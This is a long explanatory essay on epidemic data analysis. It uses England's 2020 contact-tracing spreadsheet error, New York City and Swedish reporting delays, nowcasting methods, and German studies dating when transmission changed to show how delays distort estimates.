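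They warned readers not to take the size of the estimates "at face value", because infections spread between districts and grow non-linearly. *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, the version published in the journal PNAS in 2021, gives no national totals in its abstract. It reports that proper tracing was associated with 63 percent fewer subsequent infections and 66 percent fewer deaths over six weeks, relative to cases that the tracers initially missed.

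That 63 percent describes infections accumulated over six weeks, so using it as a cut in R would be a mistake. Lowering R from 1.4 to 1.04, a cut of about a quarter, is enough to prevent 63 percent of infections over five rounds of transmission.

### Was the damage random?

The estimates are causal only if the error struck districts without regard to where cases were about to rise. Fetzer and Graeber found that cases had not been rising faster beforehand in the districts the error hit hardest, and that late referrals were unrelated to a long list of local characteristics. When they paired each district with its closest match, the estimates were only slightly smaller. Adur and Watford, for example, had very similar epidemics, but Adur had 6.3 late referrals per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.4. When they shuffled the late referrals among districts at random, the effect disappeared. Cases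 reported late in other weeks did not predict later growth.

These are good tests, but they don't rule out an outbreak that began in the same week as the error. The error hid about 1 percent of positive tests taken on 21 September and 39 percent of those taken on 27 September. A district where cases were growing that week would have more late referrals, and probably more cases afterwards, even if tracing had no effect. Expressing late referrals as a share of local cases, as Fetzer and Graeber also did, doesn't remove the bias. At the national rates for each day, a district with steady cases would have 16 of every 100 referred late, and one where cases doubled every four days would have 20. Shuffling doesn't help either, because it breaks the link with local outbreaks as well as with tracing.

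Students were returning to university that September, which could have distorted the results. Fetzer and Graeber therefore let districts follow different paths depending on their share of students and 55 other characteristics. They describe the results as virtually unchanged, but the estimate with the most controls is about 127,000 extra cases, compared with 185,000 in the main analysis. The characteristics came largely from the 2011 census, which can show where students lived but not which campuses had an outbreak in 2020.

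The timing is harder to explain by delayed tracing. The estimated effect on cases was largest in the week of 28 September. People typically take a test about eight days after infection, so most of those who tested positive that week had caught the virus between 20 and 26 September. The first missing cases were not due to reach the tracers until 25 September. The estimated rise in deaths was already statistically significant, at a lenient 10 percent threshold, in the week of 5 October. Deaths follow infection by about three weeks, so the people who died that week had mostly caught the virus in mid-September, before the tracing delays began. It looks as though the districts most affected by the error were already heading for a worse autumn than the others.

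Some of the early extra cases may also be infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Test and Trace did not advise contacts without symptoms to take a test, and Fetzer and Graeber suggest that people the tracers missed were more likely to get one if they felt slightly ill. Testing did rise in the affected districts.

*Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a Johns Hopkins expert review of the working paper, found the design strong but the size of the effect hard to believe. Each case had about three contacts for tracers to warn. One late referral could cause 25 more cases only if those contacts were infected unusually often and if tracers, when referrals arrived on time, reached contacts quickly and persuaded them to stay at home.

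A rough calculation supports this doubt. Later records show 2,702 infected people among the contacts of the delayed cases. If the delay gave each of them three more days of mixing with others, out of a seven-day infectious period, and R was 1.4, they would each infect 0.6 more people, or about 1,600 in total. With 6.5 days between successive infections, those people and everyone infected through them would add up to about 18,000 by late October. That is a seventh of the lowest estimate in the working paper, even though the calculation assumes that every contact would have isolated perfectly if they had been traced on time.

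The error may have done further damage that the calculation leaves out, by slowing tracing for everybody else when thousands of late referrals arrived at once. Among contacts who were reached, the share reached within 24 hours fell from over 80 percent to just over 60 percent and took about three weeks to recover. Rising infections would have strained the service anyway, so it's unclear how much of the drop the backlog caused.

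### Following the people affected

For *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (2023), Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues had a list of the missing cases, which the economists did not have. Several of the researchers worked at the UK Health Security Agency, which had by then replaced Public Health England. They found tracing records for 15,285 of the affected people and compared them with 43,742 others who had tested positive in the community at about the same time. Tracing took six days from the test for the delayed group and three days for the others.

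The delay probably made little difference to whether these people infected their own contacts, because most of those infections happened before they isolated. It should have mattered one step later, when infected contacts who had not been warned went on meeting people. At that step, 5.8 percent of contacts in the delayed group became cases, compared with 5.7 percent in the other group. Among contacts outside the household, the rates were 7.9 and 5.9 percent, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But only a fifth of the contacts were outside the household, and the difference amounts to about 28 extra infections among the people on record. Within households, where isolation does less to prevent infection, the rate was slightly lower in the delayed group.

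The researchers found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths. The result for deaths is very weak evidence, because at this second step only one person in the delayed group and seven in the larger comparison group died within 60 days.

Findlater and colleagues concluded that the delay had "a limited impact on population health outcomes", but their data have a serious gap. Infections were growing across England, so R was above 1, and each delayed case must have led to more than one new infection on average. The records link each delayed case to only 0.18 new cases. Most transmission involved people who never took a test or were never named to a tracer. Findlater and colleagues reasonably expect these unknown contacts to have been similar in the two groups, but a superspreading event among them would not appear in the results.

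### Why the two studies disagree

Fetzer and Graeber's estimate covers everything that happened in a district after the error, including infections among strangers, the strain on the tracing service and anything else that made cases rise in the same places. Findlater and colleagues compared individuals within the same epidemic, which removes most of the problem with local outbreaks. But the backlog may also have slowed tracing for their comparison group, and some people in that group may have caught the virus from a chain of infection that began with a delayed case. Either problem would make the delay look less harmful than it was.

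The two studies also covered delays of different lengths. Tests taken by 27 September reached the tracers at least six days later, so Fetzer and Graeber studied the worst-delayed half of the missing cases. The delay in the other study averaged three days, and many people in it were traced only slightly late. Repeating the individual comparison for only the longest delays would show whether this difference matters, and the records to do it exist.

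Together, the two studies suggest that the error caused some additional infections outside households, but probably far fewer than 125,000. The early rise in deaths is hard to reconcile with that figure, and the individual records show nothing close to it, though they can't rule out a moderate effect.

### What reviewers made of the evidence

Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, reviewed 97 studies, 85 of them based on models. Their only natural experiment on contact tracing was the study by Findlater and colleagues, which they rated as high quality and "not suggestive" of a protective effect. They did not include Fetzer and Graeber's paper among their studies of tracing, although it analysed the same spreadsheet error and reached the opposite conclusion.

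In *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*, Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) ranked the two studies the other way round, rating Fetzer and Graeber's as moderate and Findlater and colleagues' as weak. Both studies lost marks for their handling of confounders. Fetzer and Graeber's scored higher on study design because it compared districts before and after an event, while Findlater and colleagues' compared two groups of people. These ratings don't establish which estimate is closer to the truth. Nunns and colleagues found only five COVID-19 studies with a suitable comparison group and called the evidence limited.

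The Royal Society funded a broader review, *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population* (Littlecott, Herd and colleagues, 2023). The reviewers screened more than 26,000 records and kept 25 studies, including Fetzer and Graeber's but not Findlater and colleagues'. Most of the studies found that these measures reduced transmission, but none had a low risk of bias, and the reviewers could not draw any firm conclusion about the size of the effect. They also noted that a good tracing programme can look like a failure when the outcome is confirmed cases, because it finds more of them.

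Littlecott and colleagues excluded another 374 studies because they were mathematical models. Many of these added an isolation compartment to an SIR model and concluded that isolation reduces transmission, which follows from the assumption that isolated people infect nobody. The size of the reduction depends on the assumptions too, which is why modellers wanted evidence from outside the models.

Estimates of the effect of England's contact-tracing app, launched the same autumn, also depended heavily on the method. According to *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a statistical comparison of areas with more and fewer users suggested that the app prevented 594,000 cases by the end of December. A model based on how the app worked gave 284,000. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but here too the comparison between areas gave the higher estimate.

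### Choosing a value for a model

Neither this evidence nor the modelling studies that Ashcroft and colleagues collected support a single figure for the effect of tracing on R. Davis and colleagues estimate a reduction of up to 15 percent. Grassly and colleagues estimate 26 percent on top of self-isolation, if the system identifies 80 percent of cases and contacts. In a third study, by He and colleagues, adding contact tracing to a programme of testing and isolation made no difference.

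A modeller can instead estimate the value from the steps that tracing services record. *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation* rates the average time to trace someone as the easiest input to measure. Coverage is harder to measure because official figures leave out contacts whom the infected person forgot. The effect of quarantine is harder still because it requires counting the infections that happen during quarantine.

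Findlater and colleagues report that in England in autumn 2020, when there was no delay, tracers completed tracing for 83 percent of cases and 58 percent of their named contacts, which multiply to 48 percent. If the country recorded half of its infections, tracers reached at most 24 percent of all infected people's contacts. If half of those contacts heard in time and stayed at home, the share falls to 12 percent. In the formula from Keeling and colleagues' contact survey, full tracing prevents 94 percent of transmission, so a 12 percent share lowers R by about 11 percent. Both assumptions of one half are guesses, and a modeller should vary them. The 11 percent reduction is far below the 43 percent that Australia's planners assumed for case-finding as a whole, though their figure includes the isolation of cases.

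An 11 percent effect is consistent with a report that the government's scientific advisers endorsed on 21 September 2020, four days before the first case went missing, which described the system as having "a marginal impact on transmission". It is also compatible with the individual records, because losing tracing completely would raise transmission from the delayed cases by about 12 percent, which is at the upper end of the range that Findlater and colleagues could not exclude. Nationally, with a fifth of cases affected for about a week, later infections would rise by roughly 2 percent. That is around 12,000 of the 597,000 cases recorded over the six weeks, too few for a comparison of districts to detect reliably.

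The University of Texas at Austin (2022) reported an estimate that isolating contacts after two days instead of five would cut new infections by about 40 percent. England's spreadsheet error involved the same three-day difference but produced no measurable change overall. Austin's estimate may be right for a service that reaches most contacts and persuades them to isolate. In England, tracers never completed their work with more than two-fifths of named contacts even in a normal week, so it mattered much less whether the call came on day three or day six.

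## New York City, September 2020: a rise hidden by late reports

England's cases went missing because of a mistake, but ordinary reporting delays can also hide a rise. In September 2020 New York City's health department published cases by test date. The file of 26 September showed 456 cases for Monday 21 September, one short of the previous peak in July, and then a steep fall to 11 for 26 September. The epidemic was growing, but most of the people who had tested positive in the last few days were not in the file yet.

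The department warned on its website that recent figures were incomplete, but did not say by how much. Harris (2022), in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, worked this out by comparing successive versions of the file. Between 15 August and 26 September, only 4.1 percent of cases appeared on the day of the test and 87 percent appeared within five days. The average delay was 3.3 days. If 456 cases are 87 percent of the total for 21 September, the total is 524. The same calculation for 26 September, with 11 cases as 4.1 percent of the total, gives about 270. Much of the remaining fall is because 26 September was a Saturday, when fewer people get tested.

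By 7 November the department had recorded 513 cases for 21 September, inside Harris's 95 percent range of 507 to 542. Across the three most recent weeks, a statistical test found no significant difference between the corrected counts and the final ones. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.364, which seems to come from the wrong tail of the distribution. The correct value is about 0.64, so the fit is slightly better than the paper suggests.)

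Harris's method corrects only for the time between a test and its appearance in the file, roughly three days of the eleven-day lag between infection and reporting. On the CDC-based timeline used earlier, people take a test about eight days after infection, so even a perfectly corrected count for 26 September describes infections from around 18 September.

### How to make a nowcast

A nowcast starts from a table that sorts cases by the date of the event and by how long each report took to arrive. Published files usually give only a running total for each date, so an analyst has to save each day's version and subtract the one before. On 21 July, New York's file showed 9 cases for that day. The count for 21 July rose to 65 a day later and 132 the day after that, so 9 reports arrived the same day, 56 arrived one day late and 67 arrived two days late.

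The numbers in the next table are invented. All results arrive within three days, and the analyst is working at the end of day 6.

| Day of test | Reported same day | One day later | Two days later | Three days later | Total so far | Share expected by now | Nowcast | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 | complete |
| 2 | 12 | 46 | 38 | 24 | 120 | 100% | 120 | complete |
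| 3 | 14 | 58 | 40 | 28 | 140 | 100% | 140 | complete |
| 4 | 16 | 66 | 46 | – | 128 | 80% | 160 | 148–172 |
| 5 | 19 | 71 | – | – | 90 | 50% | 180 | 154–206 |
| 6 | 20 | – | – | – | 20 | 10% | 200 | 117–283 |

Reports for days 1 to 3 are complete and total 360 cases. Of these, 36 were reported on the day of the test (10 percent), 144 a day later (40 percent), 108 after two days (30 percent) and 72 after three (20 percent). By the end of day 6, the analyst should therefore have 80 percent of the cases from day 4, 50 percent from day 5 and 10 percent from day 6. Dividing each day's total by its expected share gives the nowcast. The raw totals fall after day 3, but the corrected totals rise by 20 a day throughout.

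For the uncertainty, let n be the number of reports received so far and p the share expected by now. If each case has the same chance p of having arrived, the standard error of the nowcast is approximately

√(n(1 − p)) / p

and the 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either side. For New York's 456 cases and 87 percent, this gives 507 to 541, almost the same as the range Harris obtained by repeatedly resampling the data. The ranges in the invented example are somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats the shares as known when they are estimates from only 360 cases.

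The estimate for the newest day is the least certain because the nowcast multiplies a small count by a large number. In the table, one extra report on day 6 adds ten cases to the estimate. In New York, it would have added 24. Harris's range for 26 September was 194 to 440, so cases could have been at an ordinary August level or almost back to the July peak.

Pooling every report in the table overstates the share that arrived on the same day, because the slow reports for days 4 to 6 are still missing. The pooled share is 91 out of 598, or 15 percent, and using it would reduce the nowcast for day 6 from 200 to about 131. Using only the complete days avoids this error but ignores the latest information about delays. Harris starts with the pooled shares and uses them to project each day's total. The method then recalculates each share, counting only the days for which a report with that delay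 could already have arrived, and repeats both steps until the shares stop changing.

### When the delay changes

This assumes that reports keep arriving at the same speed, but in New York they had been getting faster. Between 21 June and 1 August, the average delay was almost five days, and only 65 percent of cases appeared within five days. An analyst who applied that older pattern to 21 September would have projected about 700 cases, 36 percent too many.

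The opposite error is more dangerous. If rising infections overload the laboratories, a smaller share of cases is reported on time, and the nowcast is too low just when officials most need it. Harris found no sign of this in New York that autumn, when the average delay stayed close to three days. It could happen elsewhere, though, and delays can change quickly in either direction. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* describes a region where the share of COVID-19 deaths reported within two days rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent in two weeks. Dividing the later counts by the old share would have overstated deaths by 40 percent.

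The city's health department had already run into these problems. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* (Greene, McGough and colleagues, 2021) describes how the department began sending weekly nowcasts to its leadership on 24 March 2020. Its software also accounted for the tendency of one day's cases to resemble the previous day's, so the estimate for the newest day didn't depend entirely on a few reports.

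The 95 percent ranges from the department's first version contained the true number of cases on only 16 percent of days that spring, mainly because it allowed for far too little random variation. Allowing for more, and estimating the delay from the last two weeks instead of three, would have raised that share to 81 percent and reduced the average error from 544 cases a day to 306. A shorter window adapts faster when delays change but leaves less data for estimating them. From August the department allowed for the extra variation, chose the window according to recent delays and stopped showing estimates for weekends.

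Some errors are unrelated to reporting delays, so better estimates of the delay would not correct them. In one batch of reports, a laboratory entered its own address as every patient's home address, which distorted a week of neighbourhood nowcasts.

### The cost of ignoring recent days

Many health departments tell readers to disregard the last few days of data. This keeps readers from mistaking late reporting for a decline, but it discards the earliest evidence of a real change.

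The faster an epidemic is growing, the more an official misses by ignoring the most recent days of data. In an October report, NYU (2020) estimated that cases had been growing by 4.73 percent a day in nine New York hotspots and by 1.94 percent a day elsewhere in the city. At those rates, an official who ignored the last five days would miss a further rise of 26 percent in the hotspots and 10 percent in the rest of the city. If cases had been doubling every three days, they would have more than tripled in those five days.

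Recognising a new trend takes longer still. Suppose it takes a week of data to distinguish a real rise from noise. With up-to-date figures, cases in the hotspots would have risen 38 percent by the time the trend was clear. If the last five days of data were missing, it would take 12 days to recognise the rise, and cases would be up 74 percent.

The same loss of time would have mattered much more in the spring. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections* reports a modelling estimate that introducing control measures a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented 78 percent of deaths in the New York metropolitan area up to 3 May. Few reporting delays lose a full week, but the estimate explains why epidemiologists care about a correction that saves three days.

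### What New York decided, and when

The corrected counts might have influenced the timing of restrictions, as Harris argues, but officials knew about the rise before 26 September. In a City of New York transcript from 23 September, Mayor Bill de Blasio called for urgent action in a group of Brooklyn and Queens neighbourhoods that had about a fifth of the city's cases. Two days later, the New York City Health Department's *Health Department Issues Commissioner's Order to Non-Public Schools in Brooklyn and Queens* (2020) announced that non-public schools in eight ZIP codes had to follow safety rules or face possible closure.

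On 29 September the city's daily positivity rate, the share of tests that come back positive, was above 3 percent for the first time in months. The mayor announced fines for people who refused to wear masks and kept business closures as a possible later step. Elementary schools reopened the same day, and indoor dining was due to resume the next (Deliso, 2020, *New York City's daily positivity rate tops 3% amid 'alarming increase'*).

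On 4 October the mayor asked New York State to let the city close schools and nonessential businesses in nine ZIP codes from 7 October. The state agreed to close the schools from 6 October, a day earlier than the mayor had asked. Kim (2020) reported on 6 October that the city was still waiting for permission to close businesses. That day *Governor Cuomo Announces New Cluster Action Initiative*, from the New York Governor's Office, set out a different plan, which would begin between 7 and 9 October and apply the strictest rules at the centre of each cluster and milder ones around it.

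A better case count probably would not have brought these dates forward by much. The health department already had its own nowcasts, and Harris had published the method on 4 August in *Overcoming Reporting Delays Is Critical to Timely Epidemic Monitoring* (2020), although the analysis of September did not appear until 2022.

The corrected counts would not have crossed the city's warning threshold either. The seven-day average was 338 reported cases a day, against a threshold of 550, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2020) of the 29 September press conference. Harris's highest corrected count for any day that week was 524. When the mayor asked for closures on 4 October, the average had reached only 464, according to the New York City Mayor's Office.

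The mayor chose the nine ZIP codes because positivity there had exceeded 3 percent for at least seven days in a row. Late reports can also distort positivity, particularly if negative results take longer to arrive than positive ones. The department's software could estimate positive and negative tests separately, but it could not nowcast a percentage because it had no proper way to combine their uncertainties. The seven-day rule and the negotiations with the state probably added more delay than late reporting did.

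Correcting for late reports might have been more useful outside the hotspots. On 4 October the mayor described most of the city as holding steady, but NYU's later analysis found that cases were very probably growing there too. The department nowcast by neighbourhood, but with some 450 cases a day spread over 177 areas, most areas would have had too few cases to reveal growth of 2 percent a day. Combining the cases from all areas outside the nine hotspots would have shown the trend more clearly.

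Bershteyn, Kim and colleagues (2020), in a presentation on preventing a second wave in the city, concluded that the local restrictions stopped growth temporarily, from 10 to 29 October. By their November report, cases were rising in neighbourhoods across the city. Harris adds that state officials relaxed some measures in early November because the share of tests coming back positive had fallen, although case counts were still rising in the worst-affected parts of Brooklyn. More people at low risk were getting tested, which lowered that share but not the number of infections.

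### Sweden's deaths

Deaths usually take longer to report than cases, so the same distortion lasts longer. Sweden's Public Health Agency counted deaths by the date they occurred rather than the date they were reported, as Our World in Data explains, so its curve nearly always seemed to be falling.

The agency knew about the problem, so at its press conference on 8 May 2020 it left out the ten most recent days and ended its seven-day average on 28 April. Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2023), in *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay*, found that ten days was not enough, so the average was less current and still biased. By the press conference, the agency had recorded 69 deaths for 28 April, and the number later rose to 83. Earlier in the first wave, deaths had seemed to level out at around 60 a day, but the true peak was close to 120.

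It happened again in the autumn. On 18 November, Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, denied that deaths had suddenly risen from 20 a day to 40 or 50. The Local's *Fact check* reports that later data showed 49 deaths that day and a seven-day average of nearly 42.

Sweden's delays were also harder to correct for than New York's. Altmejd and colleagues found that about 30 percent of deaths on 2 April were reported within two working days, but only about 10 percent of deaths on 18 May. Using the April share in May would have produced an estimate a third of the correct size. Even with the correct share, the estimate is uncertain when few reports arrive early. In the paper's example, an agency expects 10 percent of a day's deaths to be reported on the first day and 5 percent on the second, and receives 20 reports each day. The true total could plausibly be anything from 207 to 368.

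Data that arrive sooner can narrow the range. In *Bayesian nowcasting with leading indicators applied to COVID-19 fatalities in Sweden*, Bergström, Günther and colleagues (2022) added intensive-care admissions from two weeks earlier to a nowcast of deaths. If admissions had risen, the model estimated a rise in deaths even before those deaths were reported. This improved the estimates in a test on data from October 2020 to May 2021. The method depends on a reasonably stable relationship between admissions and deaths, which vaccination was changing during the same period.

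Late death reports can also make a growing epidemic appear to shrink. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) estimated R in Brazil from the hospital deaths reported by 23 November 2020, and the raw figures gave an R below 1. Nowcast deaths, which include an estimate of those not yet reported, gave an R closer to the one calculated from data released the following February, when most of the missing reports had arrived.

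### Measuring a delay during an epidemic

Right truncation also affects estimates of delays such as the incubation period, the time from infection to symptoms. Among people infected last week, only those who developed symptoms quickly have become known cases. In a growing epidemic, recently infected people make up a large part of the data, so the average incubation period looks too short. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn that studies rarely address all such biases.

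A simple calculation gives the size of the error. If a delay follows an exponential distribution with a true mean of m days, and infections grow at rate r per day, the average among cases observed so far is

m / (1 + rm)

If the true mean is seven days and infections double every five days, the growth rate r is 0.139 per day and the observed mean is about 3.6 days, roughly half the true value. Incubation periods vary less than an exponential distribution implies, so the error is usually smaller for them. It can still matter, because health departments use the longest incubation periods to set the length of quarantine. Also, a modeller who puts too short a latent period into an SEIR model will underestimate R from the same growth rate.

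The error can go the other way. In Greene and colleagues' data, the median delay for cases reported in June 2020 was seven days, compared with two in each of the previous three months. The study included only people tested by the end of May, so those whose results arrived in June were the ones who had waited longer. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that laboratories had slowed down.

Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping people by the date of the first event, such as infection, and then adjusting for those whose second event has not yet happened. They advise against also correcting for the growth of the epidemic, because the two adjustments overlap and using both overestimates the delay. Even their preferred method performed poorly in simulations with very fast growth and long delays, conditions that can occur in the first weeks of a new epidemic.

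### Nowcasting at CDC in 2025 and 2026

Health agencies now have less reason to nowcast cases, because nowcasting corrects for late reports but not for infections that are never reported. People who test themselves at home generally don't report the result, and Harris cites evidence that as many as 75 percent of infections went unreported during the Omicron wave.

CDC concentrates on hospital admissions instead. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, modelling teams send its COVID-19 Forecast Hub estimates for the current week and the next three. The current-week estimate is in effect a nowcast. Each team submits at least 23 points of a probability distribution, and CDC combines the submissions by taking the median. All the teams use admissions that hospitals report to a national network, and some add other data, such as measurements of the virus in wastewater. In June 2025 the hub also began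 accepting forecasts of the share of emergency-department visits due to COVID-19, and CDC added these to its public forecasts in February 2026.

Taking the median protects the result against one team's bad assumption, but not against a mistake most teams share. CDC makes this point about data that leave out certain populations, and it also applies to late reports. If most models treat last week's incomplete count of admissions as final, the combined estimate will be too low, however many models CDC includes.

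## First-wave forecasts with and without a correction for reporting delays

Nowcasts like those in New York and Sweden fill in the last few days of a curve. Reporting delays also distort the rest of the curve, so a model fitted to it can get the epidemic's course wrong even when no reports are missing. In *Reporting delays*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing the delays from first-wave data improves forecasts for eight regions: Italy, Spain, Germany, Denmark, Romania, Turkey, China's Hubei province and its capital, Wuhan.

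### Spain's peaks in the wrong order

In Spain's published figures, daily deaths peaked on 1 April 2020. Active infections (all reported cases minus reported recoveries and deaths) peaked 22 days later, on 23 April. In most of the eight regions, deaths peaked more than a week before active infections.

A simple model can't produce this order. The SIRD model is an SIR model with a separate compartment for deaths (D). Each day, fixed shares of the infectious people (I) recover and die:

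new recoveries = γᵣ × I

new deaths = γ_d × I

Since recoveries and deaths are constant multiples of I, all three curves must peak at almost the same time. Ma and colleagues argue that the virus hardly changed during the first wave, so the recovery and death rates should have been roughly constant. They conclude that the peaks came at different times because authorities reported infections, recoveries and deaths with different delays.

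Late reports of recoveries probably explain much of the gap in Spain. The active count falls only when reported recoveries and deaths outnumber new cases, and recovery figures usually came from hospital discharges. Some countries discharged patients only after a negative test, which could come long after their symptoms had gone, and counted them as active cases until then.

### How to remove a delay

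Reported cases are the convolution of infections with a delay distribution, so a modeller who knows the distribution can calculate infections from reported cases. Suppose laboratories report half of all infections on the day they occur and the other half the next day. They report 50, 150 and 250 cases on the first three days. The 50 reports on day 1 are half of that day's infections, so 100 people were infected. The other 50 are reported on day 2, which leaves 100 reports from day 2's own infections, so 200 people were infected that day. The same steps give 300 infections for day 3.

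This procedure, called deconvolution, is sensitive to errors in the counts. If the first count is 60 by mistake, the estimates are 120, 180 and 320 instead of 100, 200 and 300, and every later estimate is also wrong by 20, alternately too high and too low. The errors are larger when a smaller share of infections is reported on the first day, because the calculation divides by that share. In one of the simulated epidemics that Ma and colleagues used, infections took 7.4 days on average to appear in the data and only 2.5 percent appeared on the first day, so one extra case in a daily count would add about 40 to that day's estimate.

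Nobody knew the true delay distributions for the eight regions, so the researchers inferred them. They assumed that each of the three series (infections, recoveries and deaths) had a flexible two-parameter delay distribution, which left six unknown numbers. For each dataset, a program tried ten million random combinations of these numbers. It undid the delays using each combination, then scored how closely the corrected series moved together by multiplying their three pairwise correlations, with 1 being a perfect match. The program kept the highest-scoring combination that produced no negative numbers of people.

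The method estimated the delays in 50 simulated epidemics to within about two days on average. This was an easy test because the epidemics were generated with the same SIRD equations that the method uses, and neither those equations nor the formula for adding delays includes random noise.

### Results in eight regions

Ma and colleagues then made pairs of forecasts from various dates in each region's first wave. For the uncorrected forecast, they fitted the SIRD model to the reported data up to that date and ran it forward. For the corrected one, they inferred the delays from the same data, removed them, fitted the model and ran it forward. They then added the delays back, since the forecast had to match what authorities would report. (One sentence in the paper describes removing the delays from the later data used to check the forecasts. Fitting the model to those data would have given away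 the answers, but the sentence is probably a slip.)

The table gives the inferred delays, the matching score and the effect on forecasts. It shows only differences between delays, because shifting all three series by the same number of days does not change their correlations.

| Region | Extra delay for infections, compared with deaths (days) | Extra delay for recoveries, compared with deaths (days) | Matching score | Effect of the correction on forecast error |
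|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 25.1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | Nearly halved |
| Spain | 6.4 | 22.7 | 0.98 | Substantially lower |
| Italy | 6.6 | 28.5 | 0.84 | Lower |
| Turkey | 24.9 | 14.1 | 0.85 | Lower |
| Germany | 16.6 | 2.7 | 0.76 | Slightly lower |
| Romania | 19.1 | 3.3 | 0.70 | Little change |
| Hubei | 21.1 | 10.0 | 0.71 | Little change |
| Wuhan | 20.6 | 14.8 | 0.63 | Little change |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 50 percent, is therefore the best case. The correction helped little in Wuhan and Hubei, probably for two reasons. The method assumes that delays follow the same distribution throughout the wave, but Hubei increased its testing capacity from 200 to 2,000 people a day by 27 January, so later infections probably reached the data faster than earlier ones. The SIRD model also fitted these two regions worst. Across all the forecasts, a worse fit to past data was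 associated with a larger forecast error (a correlation of 0.89), and removing delays can't correct a model that describes the epidemic badly. The correction also added little in Romania, where the model fitted well and the forecasts were already fairly accurate.

Ma and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use the matching score to judge in advance whether a correction will help. The three regions with the lowest scores gained least from the correction. But Denmark, which gained most, scored 0.72, almost the same as Hubei's 0.71, and Germany gained less than Denmark despite a higher score. With only eight regions, the score is at best a rough guide.

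The SIRD model is also a weak baseline. Its transmission rate, β, is constant, so once an epidemic is growing, infections in the model can fall only because people become immune, whereas in the spring of 2020 they fell mainly because people reduced their contacts. The experiment shows that removing delays can help a model this limited. A model that lets β change might gain less from the correction, because it could already account for some of the distortion. It might also gain more, because its estimate of when β changed depends on the delays.

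### Are these really reporting delays?

In the SIRD model, an infected person is as likely to die on the first day of infection as on the twentieth. In reality, people who die do so about three weeks after infection. The method can adjust only reporting delays, so it treats part of the illness as a delay in reporting deaths. If about two weeks of illness are counted this way in Germany's death series, the inferred delay from infection to report would be 16.6 days plus those two weeks, or about a month.

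The average reporting delay that Ma and colleagues inferred for Germany is much too long. In *Change points in the spread of COVID-19 question the effectiveness of nonpharmaceutical interventions*, Wieland (2020) used official records that gave the date of first symptoms for about 136,000 German cases. The average time from symptoms to report was 6.7 days. Adding five days for the incubation period gives about 12 days from infection to report. Ma and colleagues also overestimated how much the delays varied, inferring a standard deviation of 39 days for infections in Germany, compared with about six days for the delays Wieland measured.

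Some of the mismatch may come from Germany's recovery figures, which officials estimated with an algorithm instead of counting. The search range may also have mattered, since the program tried average delays of up to 30 days and Italy's result for recoveries, at least 28.5 days, is close to that limit. The inferred delays are better understood as adjustments that make three inconsistent series fit a simple model.

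Such adjustments can still improve a forecast. When a modeller removes a delay and later adds it back, much of the error in its estimated length cancels, as CHIME's two errors did while growth was steady. When the purpose is to date a change in transmission, the modeller removes the delay without adding it back, so the error doesn't cancel.

### Which German measure worked?

Germany introduced three sets of measures in March 2020. Organisers began cancelling events with more than 1,000 people around 9 March. Schools, childcare centres and many shops closed on 16 March. On 23 March a contact ban took effect and the remaining non-essential shops closed.

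Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19 reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, estimated when transmission had changed. They fitted an SIR model to reported cases up to 21 April, allowing β to change three times. They assumed that every infection appeared in the data exactly D days after it occurred, apart from an adjustment for weekends. They estimated D together with the other parameters, at 11.4 days.

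They found that daily growth slowed close to the dates of the measures, falling from 30 to 12 percent around 7 March, to 2 percent around 16 March and to −3 percent around 24 March. They concluded that "the full extent of interventions was necessary to stop exponential growth", meaning that infections would have kept rising without the contact ban.

The choice of D greatly affects the estimated date of a change in transmission. The table shows when transmission would have changed under three assumed delays if growth in reported cases slowed abruptly on 27 March.

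| Assumed time from infection to report | Date transmission changed | Nearest measure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20 March | Contact ban (23 March) |
| 11 days | 16 March | School and shop closures (16 March) |
| 15 days | 12 March | Cancelled events (around 9 March) |

An error of four days in either direction is enough to change which measure is nearest to the change in infections. With the shortest delay, that change falls on 20 March, so it can't be an effect of the ban that started three days later. According to Wieland, several economic studies of Germany had assumed only two or three days from symptoms to report, or seven or eight days from infection to report.

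Case data alone can't separate the date of a change in transmission from the reporting delay. In the SIR model, a change on date t appears in reported cases on date t + D, where D is the delay, so the case curve determines only the sum. To separate the two, Dehning and colleagues specified in advance roughly when the changes should occur. For the school closures and the contact ban, they allowed a standard deviation of only one day around the official date. The close match between measures and changes therefore partly reflects this assumption. But they got similar results with looser assumptions, and their estimated delay of 11.4 days agrees well with the 12 days that Wieland's records imply.

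### Evidence from the dates of symptoms

The average delay was about right, but delays varied between patients and became shorter during March. If the time from infection to report falls from 14 days to 11 over 14 days of infections, those infections are reported in 11 days. Daily reports then run 27 percent above their usual level, so an epidemic that has stopped growing can still seem to be growing.

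Symptom onset dates avoid most of this problem because only the incubation period separates them from infection. In *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany*, Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021) used the recorded onset dates and estimated the missing ones, about 28 percent of the total. They then inferred infection dates by deconvolution, using a published distribution of incubation periods, and did not specify in advance when the changes should occur. Wieland also started from symptom onset dates but subtracted five days from each.

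| Analysis | Starting data | Infections begin to fall | Daily growth just before the late-March change | Daily growth after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehning and colleagues | Report dates | Around 24 March | 2% | −3% |
| Wieland | Symptom dates | 8 March | −1.3% | −5.4% |
| Küchenhoff and colleagues | Symptom dates | 10 March | −2% | −6% |

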